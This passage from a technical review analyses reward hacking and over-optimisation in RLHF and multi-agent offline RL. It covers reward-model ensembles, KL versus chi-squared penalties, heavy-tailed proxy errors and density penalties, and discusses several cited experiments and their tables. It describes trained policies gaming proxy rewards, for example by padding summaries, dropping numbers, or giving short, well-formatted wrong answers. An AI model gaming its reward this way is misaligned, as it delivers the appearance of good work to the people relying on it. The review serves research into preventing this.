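With separate pretraining, the reward still fell, but only after the policy had moved further. Combining the scores more cautiously made little difference overall. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean raised the result for shared pretraining at the weakest penalty from 0.04 to 0.24, but lowered that for separate pretraining from 1.22 to 0.64. Across all the tests, the mean was usually the best rule or close to it.

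The larger model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it could share their errors. A different language model, which was not trained on those data, detected more reward hacking in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### Errors that every model shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in behaviour that all members of an ensemble rewarded, and found five. On the assistant task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. After training with a separately pretrained ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Summaries trained for faithfulness to a news article became shorter and left out numbers.

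Some of these errors began as weak patterns in the data. For example, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and every reward model extended that preference to lengths not found in the data. Omitting numbers is an easy way to avoid factual mistakes, so every model that checks faithfulness is likely to reward it. In both cases the models resemble the three that gave answer C a score of 8.

Disagreement between proxy models is a good guide to uncertainty on borderline cases, where small differences in training change the result. It is unreliable far from the training data, where optimisation takes the policy, because models of the same kind may all extrapolate in the same direction.

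### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Coste and colleagues also found that an ensemble whose members shared pretraining was not enough to prevent over-optimisation in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The studies differ more in what they count as an error.

In the gold-model design, the gold model's quirks are part of the true reward. If it scores long answers higher, proxies trained on its labels learn to do the same, and the resulting longer answers count as an improvement. A proxy is wrong only where it fails to imitate the gold model. Many of these errors probably came from the proxies' small size and the randomly flipped labels. Random label errors have no consistent direction, so models that start differently may learn different errors from them, whereas a habit shared by human annotators shifts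 all the models in the same direction.

One of Coste and colleagues' sample questions shows that a gold score may be a poor guide to accuracy. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on the lowest score put Seattle–Tacoma airport 43 miles away, and the policy trained with the variance penalty put it 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south. The paper counts both answers among its good results, and they are better than a single model's long and repetitive answer. A policy of this size may not have learned the distance, so the errors need not come from over-optimisation.

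An ensemble therefore seems to work well against errors that vary between training runs and poorly against errors that come from the data or the kind of model. The 75% gain comes from a test with many errors of the first type, so it doesn't predict how much an ensemble would help with human feedback.

### Later work on ensembles

Theory gives the same division. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close enough to the true reward on the base model's responses, a policy trained on the proxy will also score well on the true reward. It then applies this to the average of many reward models, such as those from different training runs. Averaging brings the proxy closer to the true reward only by reducing the errors that differ between models. For example, if the shared part of each model's error has a variance of 1 and the individual part a variance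 of 4, the average squared error is 5 for one model, 1.8 for five and 1.04 for a hundred. Adding more models cannot bring it below 1, and disagreement between the models would reveal only the individual part.

How well disagreement reveals errors depends on how the models were made. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that different seeds, or even different models, do not guarantee different errors once a policy optimises against them. It cites 2022 experiments by Gleave and Irving, who trained an ensemble of reward models on resampled data. The models' disagreement was only weakly related to their errors, and using it to choose which comparisons to collect worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the models being similar because they shared one pretrained base.

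Most practical methods nevertheless share one pretrained base, because pretraining several takes a lot of compute. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the predominant way to measure a reward model's uncertainty and lists several versions that need less compute. Some train only small scoring layers on top of one pretrained model. Others add small trainable adapters to it, or switch off random parts of a single network on each pass. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which adapters prevented reward hacking better than separate scoring layers did. All these versions share the pretrained base, which Eisenstein and colleagues found was the component most worth varying.

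*PIRA* (Xue, 2025) averages one reward model's scores over several wordings of the instruction to judge a response, and over random changes to the model's scoring layer. It does not penalise disagreement. In a small test of reinforcement learning, the gold reward rose throughout training, while with an ordinary reward model it peaked and fell. On one dataset, adding an instruction raised the reward model's accuracy from 64.3% to 73.0%, and averaging added only 2.5 points more. The better result in reinforcement learning may therefore be due as much to a more accurate reward model as to averaging.

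Disagreement between people is another possible signal. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts a reward when the models disagree and also when three simulated annotators give different scores. This could identify cases where the goal itself is ambiguous, but it would not catch flattery if all three annotators overrated it.

### Rewards that measure different things

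Developers often add up rewards for different qualities, such as correctness, format and length. This resembles an ensemble, but the rewards are supposed to disagree. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding rewards with fixed weights can cause reward hacking even if each reward measures its own quality correctly.

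A language model was trained on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length, each worth up to 1. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the average reward for correctness fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn 2 out of 3. Correct answers then became so rare that training had few of them to reinforce.

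Their remedy raises the weight of any reward that is low, unstable or no longer improving. The next table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Correct answers | Average of the three rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 46.0 |
| Fixed weights | 37.5% | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7% | 66.8 |

In the mathematics experiment, fixed weights gave the highest combined score but the fewest correct answers. Adding the rewards together hid a clear conflict between them. These rewards were programmed rules, so the result does not concern errors in a learned preference model. The method also helped with scores from learned reward models, but less, because those scores tended to rise and fall together.

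### Distance from a reference policy

Measuring distance from the data could in principle catch errors that all the reward models share. A policy that turns half its responses into lists has moved away from its starting point, whatever the reward models predict. But it is hard to choose a distance measure that grows when the proxy becomes unreliable.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward under ordinary behaviour, which they call the base policy. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy until the true reward is lower than under the base policy.

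Suppose we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. If their correlation is $\rho$, then

$$\text{proxy} = \rho \cdot \text{true reward} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\cdot\text{error}$$

where the error also has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. Training can raise the average error only by changing how often the agent visits each combination of state and action. Write $\mu_\pi$ for these frequencies under the new policy and $\mu_0$ for those under the base policy, with later steps counting for less. The chi-squared divergence between them is

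$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

The average error can rise by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Putting this into the first equation and rearranging gives the guarantee:

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{gain in proxy} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a policy that gains 1 in proxy reward at a divergence of 1 must gain at least 0.5 in true reward. If reaching the same proxy reward took a divergence of 4, the bound would be −0.25, so true reward could fall. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy with a positive bound exists. It also applies only if the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does, and the developer has to estimate the proxy's correlation with a true reward that nobody can observe.

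### Why comparing actions is not enough

The usual KL penalty compares the new policy's action choices with the base policy's in each state the new policy reaches. Small differences in those choices can take an agent to very different places. For example, a warehouse robot might be able to drive into an alley it can't leave. Suppose that at each step outside the alley, the base policy enters it with probability 0.1% and the new policy with probability 1%. The KL divergence between these choices is only 0.014 nats per step, but over 100 steps the average share of time spent in the alley rises from 5% to 37%.

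Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on differences in action choices can guarantee a minimum change in true reward. A penalty on differences in visited states and actions can, because it measures how often the policy reaches each state. In their example, a program gives insulin to a simulated patient. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy stays close to it in its actions, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

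The two kinds of distance are the same for a chatbot that gives a single response, because its action does not lead to further states. They differ when a language model holds a long conversation or uses tools.

Chi-squared divergence also penalises rare behaviour more heavily than KL divergence. If a response becomes 100 times more likely, it contributes log 100, or 4.6, to the average that defines KL divergence, but 99 to the average that defines chi-squared divergence.

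An agent's visit frequencies are hard to calculate directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and use its output to estimate the divergence. This estimate, like the proxy reward, is learned, so it may be wrong in unfamiliar states.

### How well the penalty worked

They tested the penalties in traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators that Pan and colleagues had also used, in a small grid world with tomato plants, and on a language model. Only the language model's proxy was a learned reward model. The next table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose, and higher is better.

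| Policy | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose | Grid world | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | n/a |
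| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | n/a |

On the glucose task, comparing actions gave no improvement over the base policy, while comparing states and actions achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. On the epidemic task, comparing states and actions achieved only 11%. A conservative objective can therefore prevent a disaster but still miss most of the possible improvement.

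The paper says that comparing visited states consistently beats comparing actions, but this depends on which version of the state penalty is used. A chi-squared penalty on states alone scored −2.18 on the traffic task, hardly better than the base policy. For the language model, chi-squared divergence beat KL divergence by only 0.13, less than the variation among the KL runs.

The table also shows results for each method at the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, which a real developer could not use to choose the strength. But penalties on visited states and actions tended to work over a wider range of strengths, so guessing the strength would be less risky with them.

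Distance at one stage of training may also be a poor guide to safety at the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that, for reasoning models, more conservative offline training can increase reward hacking in later online training when the hacking comes from unfamiliar responses. Developers often assume the opposite, that a model trained offline to stay near its reference policy will be safer when it later learns from new experience.

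### Rare but enormous errors

KL divergence has a further weakness if the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of one larger than a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size increases. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward under a KL penalty while its true reward is no better than the base model's.

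KL divergence increases little when a policy shifts a small share of its responses to ones that were previously very unlikely. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$. Errors above a million then have a probability of $10^{-18}$. A policy that produces such responses once in a thousand times raises its average proxy reward by at least 1,000, with a KL divergence of only about 0.03 nats. The other 999 responses are as before, so the average true reward hardly changes.

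If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, equally rare responses would have errors of only about 8.8. The same shift would still add 0.03 nats of KL divergence but raise the average proxy reward by just 0.009, so raising the true reward would be a better use of the permitted divergence. For light-tailed errors like these, Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the KL penalty allows the best policies to reach arbitrarily high true reward.

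That reassuring result depends on more than light-tailed errors. A modest error can still do harm if it is systematically larger on worse responses, as when a proxy overrates padded summaries or flattery. The theorem also concerns an idealised optimum, and a true reward with a maximum can't grow without limit.

Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found the scores consistent with light tails, so the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured probably has another cause, such as extrapolation. Heavy tails may still matter for other sources of reward, because many real-world quantities have them.

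Penalising chi-squared divergence would prevent the exploit in the example. The divergence there is about $10^{12}$, and its square root, a million, far exceeds the gain of 1,000. This protection requires the error to have finite variance, because otherwise the correlation in Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee is undefined.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from related theorems. In the cases these theorems cover, the effect of optimising the proxy depends mainly on whether the error or the true reward has the heavier tail. Optimisation remains useful if the true reward does, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail becomes heavier. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can measure these tails without knowing the true reward, that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose systems, and that developers should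 therefore limit optimisation in advance.

Their case for a limit is stronger than their case for the default. Not knowing how heavy the tail is gives a reason for caution, but it doesn't make a heavy tail more likely than a light one. The theorems also cover only particular families of distributions, and the one direct measurement here, by Kwa and colleagues, suggests light tails in the reward models they examined.

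### One blind spot for all the agents

When several agents train on one reward model, they all inherit its errors. Suppose a reward model has a 10% chance of overrating a shortcut that does harm only if three agents take it together. The chance that all three agents train on a model that overrates it is 10% if they share one model, but 0.1% if each has its own and the models' errors are independent. Real models trained on the same comparisons would fall in between, and if the comparisons themselves are biased, separate models could be no better than a single one.

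An ensemble may not help even with simple joint errors. In the example of the two robots at a narrow passage, the reward model added a separate contribution from each robot's move, so it predicted a reward of 4 for a collision whose true reward was −4. Any model of that form that fits the other three joint actions exactly must also predict 4. Five such models trained with different seeds would make the same predictions, and all three rules for combining their scores would send both robots into the passage.

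A model that allows the moves to interact could fit the same data whatever value it gives the collision. An ensemble with several such models could therefore disagree about that value. For groups of agents, ensemble members should differ in how they represent interaction, not just in their random seeds.

Distance from the data can also miss errors if a developer measures it separately for each agent. Suppose the recordings show exactly one of two robots going at each meeting, with each robot going half the time. If the robots instead each decide independently at random, going half the time, their distance by this measure is zero, yet they sometimes collide. Measured on joint actions, the distance is infinite, because the recordings contain no collisions.

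Joint distance would thus detect the error, but Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee weakens quickly as agents are added. Chi-squared divergence compounds across independent agents, as the joint penalty in conservative Q-learning did, so ten agents with a divergence of 0.5 each have a joint divergence of 56.7. Suppose the team's reward is the sum of ten unrelated individual rewards, and the proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with each of them. One agent that raised its proxy as much as a divergence of 0.5 allows would be guaranteed a gain of 0.35 standard deviations in true reward. For ten such agents together, the guarantee rules out only losses larger than 2.9 standard deviations, even though no agent's behaviour has changed and none of them interact. A developer who knew that the agents did not interact could apply the guarantee to each one separately, but doing so for agents that do interact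 would miss the collisions.

The ensemble experiments by Coste, Eisenstein, Xue and their colleagues each trained one policy at a time, so they did not measure how often reward models agree on a joint action that all of them overrate.

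## What direct tests with learned preferences show

Zhang and colleagues tested conservative training in groups directly by training several agents on a reward learned from comparisons, with and without a conservative term. The term raised the agents' true reward on all four tasks, and on one task the agents earned nothing without it. But the experiments don't show whether the term protected the agents from errors in the learned reward, kept their value estimates under control, or simply made them copy good players.

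### Simulated games and simulated judges

In Spread, agents try to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Tag, three predators chase a faster prey, which follows a fixed policy. In Reference, each of two agents must reach a landmark that only the other knows, so they have to communicate. In Overcooked, two cooks gather ingredients, cook them and serve the dishes. Rewards in Overcooked are rare, and a game lasts 400 steps, compared with 26 in the other tasks. On every task, the agents train to raise the team's total reward.

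To produce data, the researchers trained expert agents by ordinary reinforcement learning and kept some earlier, weaker versions as rookies. They recorded games played by teams of experts, teams of rookies, teams acting at random, and teams of experts with one rookie. Each dataset held 38,400 games (960 for Overcooked) and ten times as many comparisons.

The researchers simulated the preference judgements instead of collecting them from people. They standardised each game's return (its total true reward), multiplied it by 5 and sampled the winner of each comparison using the Bradley–Terry formula. A game is preferred 99.3% of the time if its return is one standard deviation higher than its rival's, and 62% of the time if it is a tenth of a standard deviation higher. Real annotators would be less consistent, and they might share a bias, such as a liking for flattery. The reward model in these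 experiments can go wrong only because the data are unsuitable or the model fits them badly.

### How the agents learn

The method has four steps:

1. Fit a reward model that scores each agent's action at each step, so that the totals predict the comparisons.
2. Train an imitation model on the same recordings to estimate how likely each action is in each state.
3. Standardise the learned rewards and add a penalty for actions that are unlikely under the imitation model.
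4. Train the agents offline on the combined reward by Q-learning, with one value estimate per agent and their plain sum as the team's value.

If a three-step game is worth 6, a model that awards 2 at each step predicts the same comparisons as one that awards all 6 at the end. Agents learn more easily from the even version, so the researchers add a smoothing term to the loss:

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \log \sigma\big(y_i\,(r_i(\tau_1) - r_i(\tau_2))\big)\Big] + \frac{\alpha}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h (r_h - r_{h+1})^2\Big]$$

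Here $r_i(\tau)$ is agent $i$'s total learned reward in game $\tau$, $y_i$ is 1 if its label favours the first game and −1 if not, and $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry formula. The second part sums the squared changes between consecutive steps, which total 0 for the even version and 36 for the other.

The agents then train to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h r_{\text{std}}(s_h, \mathbf{a}_h) + \beta \log \pi_b(\mathbf{a}_h \mid s_h)\Big]$$

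where $r_{\text{std}}$ is the standardised learned reward, $\pi_b$ is the probability that the imitation model gives to the joint action, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is zero for an action that the data always show and very negative for one that they rarely show.

The density penalty differs slightly from a KL penalty. Suppose a robot in the data went at 60% of meetings and waited at 40%. A KL penalty would be zero for a policy that copied these proportions. The density penalty is 0.67 per meeting for that policy and only 0.51 for one that always goes, so it pushes the robot towards the most common action.

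Both the reward model and the value estimate add up separate terms for each agent, as did the reward model that overestimated the reward for collisions between the two robots. Such a model can reflect a collision only through the state that follows, such as two agents in one place.

### Results with and without the penalty

The next table shows the average true return (higher is better) over ten runs, on data with equal shares of the four kinds of team.

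| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | −22.6 | −22.0 | −20.8 | −20.5 | −20.4 |
| Tag | 4.1 | 4.3 | 11.0 | 28.9 | 29.5 |
| Reference | −19.7 | −19.4 | −18.9 | −18.3 | −18.5 |
| Overcooked | 0.0 | 0.0 | 149.5 | 238.9 | 240.0 |

The penalty made a modest difference in Spread and Reference and a very large one in Tag and Overcooked. With $\beta = 1$, the Overcooked runs had a standard deviation of 87, so some teams learned to cook well and others didn't. The strongest penalty did worse than the next strongest only in Reference, and that difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

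Removing smoothing lowered the return from −20.8 to −22.2 in Spread and from −18.9 to −21.9 in Reference, but raised it slightly in the other two tasks. In Spread and Reference, the unsmoothed reward models predicted the comparisons slightly better than the smoothed ones, even though training on them gave lower returns.

### Why a very strong penalty did no harm

A penalty can usually be too strong, but Zhang and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 10 and 100 with some confidence because they clip the penalty term at a minimum of −10. The effect of clipping depends on how common an action is in the data.

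| Probability of the action in the data | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −0.05 | −0.5 | −5.1 |
| 50% | −0.7 | −6.9 | −10 |
| 10% | −2.3 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.1% | −6.9 | −10 | −10 |

With $\beta = 100$, every action with a probability below about 90% gets the same clipped penalty. Raising $\beta$ from 10 to 100 therefore cannot make a rare action less attractive, and the results at 100 are weak evidence about how strong an unclipped penalty could safely be.

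The researchers' further claim that clipping stops the penalty from dominating the reward is doubtful. Standardising gives each agent's learned reward a standard deviation of 1, so a penalty of 10 is ten times the reward's typical variation. Only a rare, large reward could match it, such as one that arrives once in a hundred steps, which would be about 10 after standardising. In most other steps, agents trained with a $\beta$ of 10 or more may largely be following the data.

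### Copying the experts

Following the data can work very well when some of the data come from experts. In the evenly mixed Overcooked data, a given cook is an expert 37.5% of the time, a rookie 37.5% and random 25%. Suppose there are six actions, experts always choose the right one, and rookies choose it half the time and otherwise pick evenly among the rest. In a state that all of them reach equally often, the right action then has a probability of about 60% and each wrong one about 8%. An agent that ignored the learned reward and always took the most common action would play like an expert.

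The quality of the learned rewards makes this explanation more plausible. The paper's appendix reports the mean squared difference $D$ between the standardised learned and true rewards at each step. Both have a variance of 1, so their correlation is $1 - D/2$. The next table compares this correlation with the effect of the penalty, again on the evenly mixed data.

| Task | Correlation of learned and true reward | Return at β = 0 | Return at β = 100 |
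|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.78 | −22.6 | −20.4 |
| Reference | 0.41 | −19.7 | −18.5 |
| Tag | 0.27 | 4.1 | 29.5 |
| Overcooked | −0.02 | 0.0 | 240.0 |

The penalty helped most where the learned reward was worst. This could be because the penalty stopped agents from exploiting errors in the reward, or because copying took the place of a useless reward. In Overcooked, the agents did extremely well even though the learned reward had essentially no correlation with the true reward from step to step.

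Zhang and colleagues warn that this measure can underrate a model. A model that rewards cooking a dish instead of serving it would give nearly the same total reward per game and might train agents that play well, but the correlation would be about zero because the rewards would arrive at the wrong steps. Correlating the totals of whole games would show whether that happened.

The paper has no baseline that chooses actions from the imitation model alone. If such a baseline also scored 240 in Overcooked, the learned reward would have added nothing there. Imitation is often hard to beat even when the true rewards are known. On one StarCraft dataset in *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026), imitation had a return of 16.7, compared with 15.3 for multi-agent conservative Q-learning, 15.1 for OMAR and 16.8 for CFCQL. *DLM* (2026) reports that a language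 model trained on recorded StarCraft games, without any reward, matched multi-agent conservative Q-learning.

### Expert data that taught the agents little

The researchers also varied the mixture of games, with the penalty on throughout.

| Experts | Experts with one rookie | Rookies | Random | Overcooked | Reference | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 238.9 | −18.9 | −21.2 |
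| 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 221.8 | −18.8 | −21.0 |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 35.3 | −18.8 | −21.0 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.4 | −29.0 | −21.0 |

In Overcooked, agents did worse as the data contained more expert games. The mix of data hardly mattered in Spread, and in Tag the share of expert play mattered more than variety. If the penalty only made agents copy the data, expert-only data should have given the best results. Either the learned reward led the agents to depart from expert play, or the imitation model failed to reproduce that play.

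The learned reward is a likely source of the problem. When every recorded game is good, comparing games reveals little about what makes play good or bad. Reference reports a correlation between learned and true rewards of 0.41 to 0.46 for the three mixed datasets but −0.17 for expert-only data. Standardising the reward worsens this because it scales up even a nearly constant reward until its meaningless variation is as large as a real signal.

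A different risk with mixed data is that the reward model could learn to recognise experts' opening habits instead of the behaviour that earns the reward. Experts who trained together often start a game with the same moves or messages, so an agent could collect proxy reward by copying these and doing nothing useful afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such shortcuts occur, and that varied data and smoothing reduce them, but they did not measure how often their trained agents exploited one.

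The form of the penalty may also have contributed. It changes only the rewards of recorded actions, so an action that never appears in the data receives no penalty, and the learner has to extrapolate its value. Expert games contain few blunders to penalise. Games with a rookie include blunders even at advanced stages that random cooks would seldom reach, so the penalty can lower the value of those actions. Conservative Q-learning does not have this gap, because its penalty also applies to unrecorded actions.

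Bad guesses about unrecorded actions can't be the whole explanation, however. A second method, MABCQ, should be much less vulnerable to them because it chooses only among actions that are likely under an imitation model. Yet its returns in Overcooked were almost the same, falling from 239.3 on the most varied data to 1.1 on expert-only data. An imitation baseline on the expert-only data would help here too. A high score would mean that the learned reward caused the low returns, and a low score would mean that imitation itself had failed.

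The researchers interpret the comparison as support for unilateral coverage because adding teams with one rookie helped so much in Overcooked. But these agents train on a shared team reward, for which the theory requires data only on a good joint policy. A simpler explanation is that expert-only data failed because its comparisons were uninformative. Changing the mixture also changed the data for the reward model, the imitation model and the policy at once. Training the reward model on varied data and the policy on expert data, and then the reverse, would show which needs the variety.

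### A failure with two possible causes

The return of zero in Overcooked without a penalty looks like over-optimisation, but runaway value estimates for unrecorded actions could produce the same result.

The appendix shows the reward model's loss falling during its own training, and it plots learned and true rewards for sample games. It does not track the learned and true returns while the policy trains, so it cannot show the rise and fall that defines over-optimisation.

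The results of a third method, MAIQL, suggest that overrated unrecorded actions were not the only problem. MAIQL is a multi-agent form of implicit Q-learning that estimates the value of good actions from recorded ones alone, so it should avoid that problem. Yet it earned only 16.6 on the evenly mixed Overcooked data and nothing on the other mixtures. Zhang and colleagues think that it needs a more accurate reward model than the other methods do. It may also have needed different settings, since they used the same value of its main parameter in all experiments.

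Two more measurements would probably settle the question. The first is a run that uses the true recorded rewards and no penalty. If that also failed, the learned reward would not be needed to explain the failure. The second is the learned return that the failed cooks earned in the simulator. A high learned return would mean that they had found behaviour that the reward model overrated, while a low one would suggest that errors in the value estimates caused the failure.

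### Larger groups

Zhang and colleagues also ran Spread with four to seven agents, keeping $\beta$ at 1. The next table gives the true return per agent for the dataset with half expert games, the expert-only dataset and random play.

| Agents | Half expert games | Expert games only | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −31.1 | −31.7 | −50.8 |
| 5 | −28.3 | −28.8 | −36.9 |
| 6 | −26.9 | −27.2 | −28.6 |
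| 7 | −25.5 | −26.3 | −23.6 |

Training on the half-expert data beat random play by almost 20 points with four agents but did worse than random play with seven. But random play itself improved by 27 points as the group grew, so the task must have changed considerably. There was also no run without the penalty at any of these group sizes, so it is impossible to tell whether the penalty, the reward model or the task caused the decline.

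*O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) tested groups of up to 20 agents and included the missing imitation baseline. It simulated preferences over StarCraft games in two ways. In one, a rule always preferred the game from the stronger set of recordings. In the other, GPT-4o compared the two games' final states, including the survivors' health and the number of deaths on each side. Each task had 2,000 pairs of games.

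Their own method, O-MAPL, does without a separate reward model. It learns Q-values directly from the comparisons, using the fact that they imply a reward for each step:

$$r(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \gamma\, V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The method adjusts $Q$ until these implied rewards predict the preferences. Each agent then imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by $e^{(Q-V)/\beta}$. An action gets a weight of 2.7 if its Q-value is $\beta$ above the state's value, and 0.37 if it is $\beta$ below. The derivation includes a KL penalty towards the behaviour policy, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

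Bui and colleagues compared O-MAPL with plain imitation of the preferred games, and with a two-stage method that first fits a reward model and then trains the agents with OMIGA, an offline method that keeps policies close to the data. Averaging their results over the three StarCraft factions, for battles between equal numbers and the rule-based preferences, gives these win rates:

| Agents | Imitation | Reward model, then OMIGA | O-MAPL |
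|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.7% | 38.7% | 43.0% |
| 10 | 29.4% | 31.5% | 38.9% |
| 20 | 24.3% | 17.7% | 35.9% |

The reward model clearly outperformed imitation with five agents but did worse than imitation with twenty. With GPT-4o's preferences, its lead over imitation also fell as the number of agents grew, from 5.1 points to 3.6 and then to −0.1. O-MAPL stayed ahead at every size, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that weighted imitation is more stable than training a policy to maximise value estimates.

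These figures suggest that learned rewards become harder to use as groups grow, but the evidence is not strong. Each result comes from four runs, with standard deviations that often exceed 20 points. Every group size also used 2,000 comparisons, so larger groups had fewer per agent. In addition, the rule-based preferences depend on which set a game came from, not on what happened in it, so a reward model could predict them by using any habit that identifies the stronger players as a shortcut.

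Both the two-stage method and O-MAPL are conservative, and neither was tested in this comparison without its conservatism. The results show that a conservative learner with a learned reward can do worse than imitation. On one map, the two-stage method won 49.0% of battles, while imitation won 89.3%. The comparison does not show whether the learner was too conservative, not conservative enough, or misled by its reward model.

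Nika and colleagues call research on learning from preferences in groups of agents "remarkably limited", though it is growing. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) cites at least four other methods, including a version of direct preference optimisation for groups trained offline. The ablation by Zhang and colleagues still appears to be the only published comparison of a group trained on a learned reward with and without a conservative term. Zhang and colleagues leave groups of language models to future work.

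### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would track three quantities throughout training to separate the possible causes of a failure: the return the learner predicts, the proxy return the agents earn, and their gold return. In a simulated game, the game's own reward can serve as the gold reward, as long as the learner has no access to it.

| Expected return | Actual proxy return | Gold return | Likely cause |
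|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The reward model overrates the behaviour |
| High | Low | Low | The value estimates are too high |
| Low | Low | Low | The penalty is too strong, or training has failed for another reason |

The researchers would then vary three things separately:

- **The number of learning agents.** In a team of eight, one, four or all eight agents would learn while the others kept their recorded policies. The task and the data would stay the same, unlike in Spread, where adding agents changed the task.
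- **Coverage.** The recordings would contain good joint play only, good play with deviations by one agent at a time, or good play with deviations by several agents together. The total number of games would not change.
- **The penalty.** The options would be no penalty, a density penalty on each agent's own action, a density penalty on the joint action, and a penalty for disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. None of them would have a clipping limit.

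This gives 36 combinations. Running each one ten times with the learned reward and ten times with the true reward would take 720 runs at a single penalty strength, plus an imitation baseline for each dataset. That is a lot of training, but the games are small.

In further runs, the agents could practise in the simulator while a fixed reward model scores their behaviour. Practice would correct most errors in the value estimates, so if the gold return fell while the proxy return kept rising, errors in the reward model would explain the fall. If this happened with eight learners but not with one, interaction would be the cause. If a penalty on joint actions then prevented the fall and a penalty on each agent's own actions did not, the reward model's errors would be in unfamiliar combinations of familiar actions.
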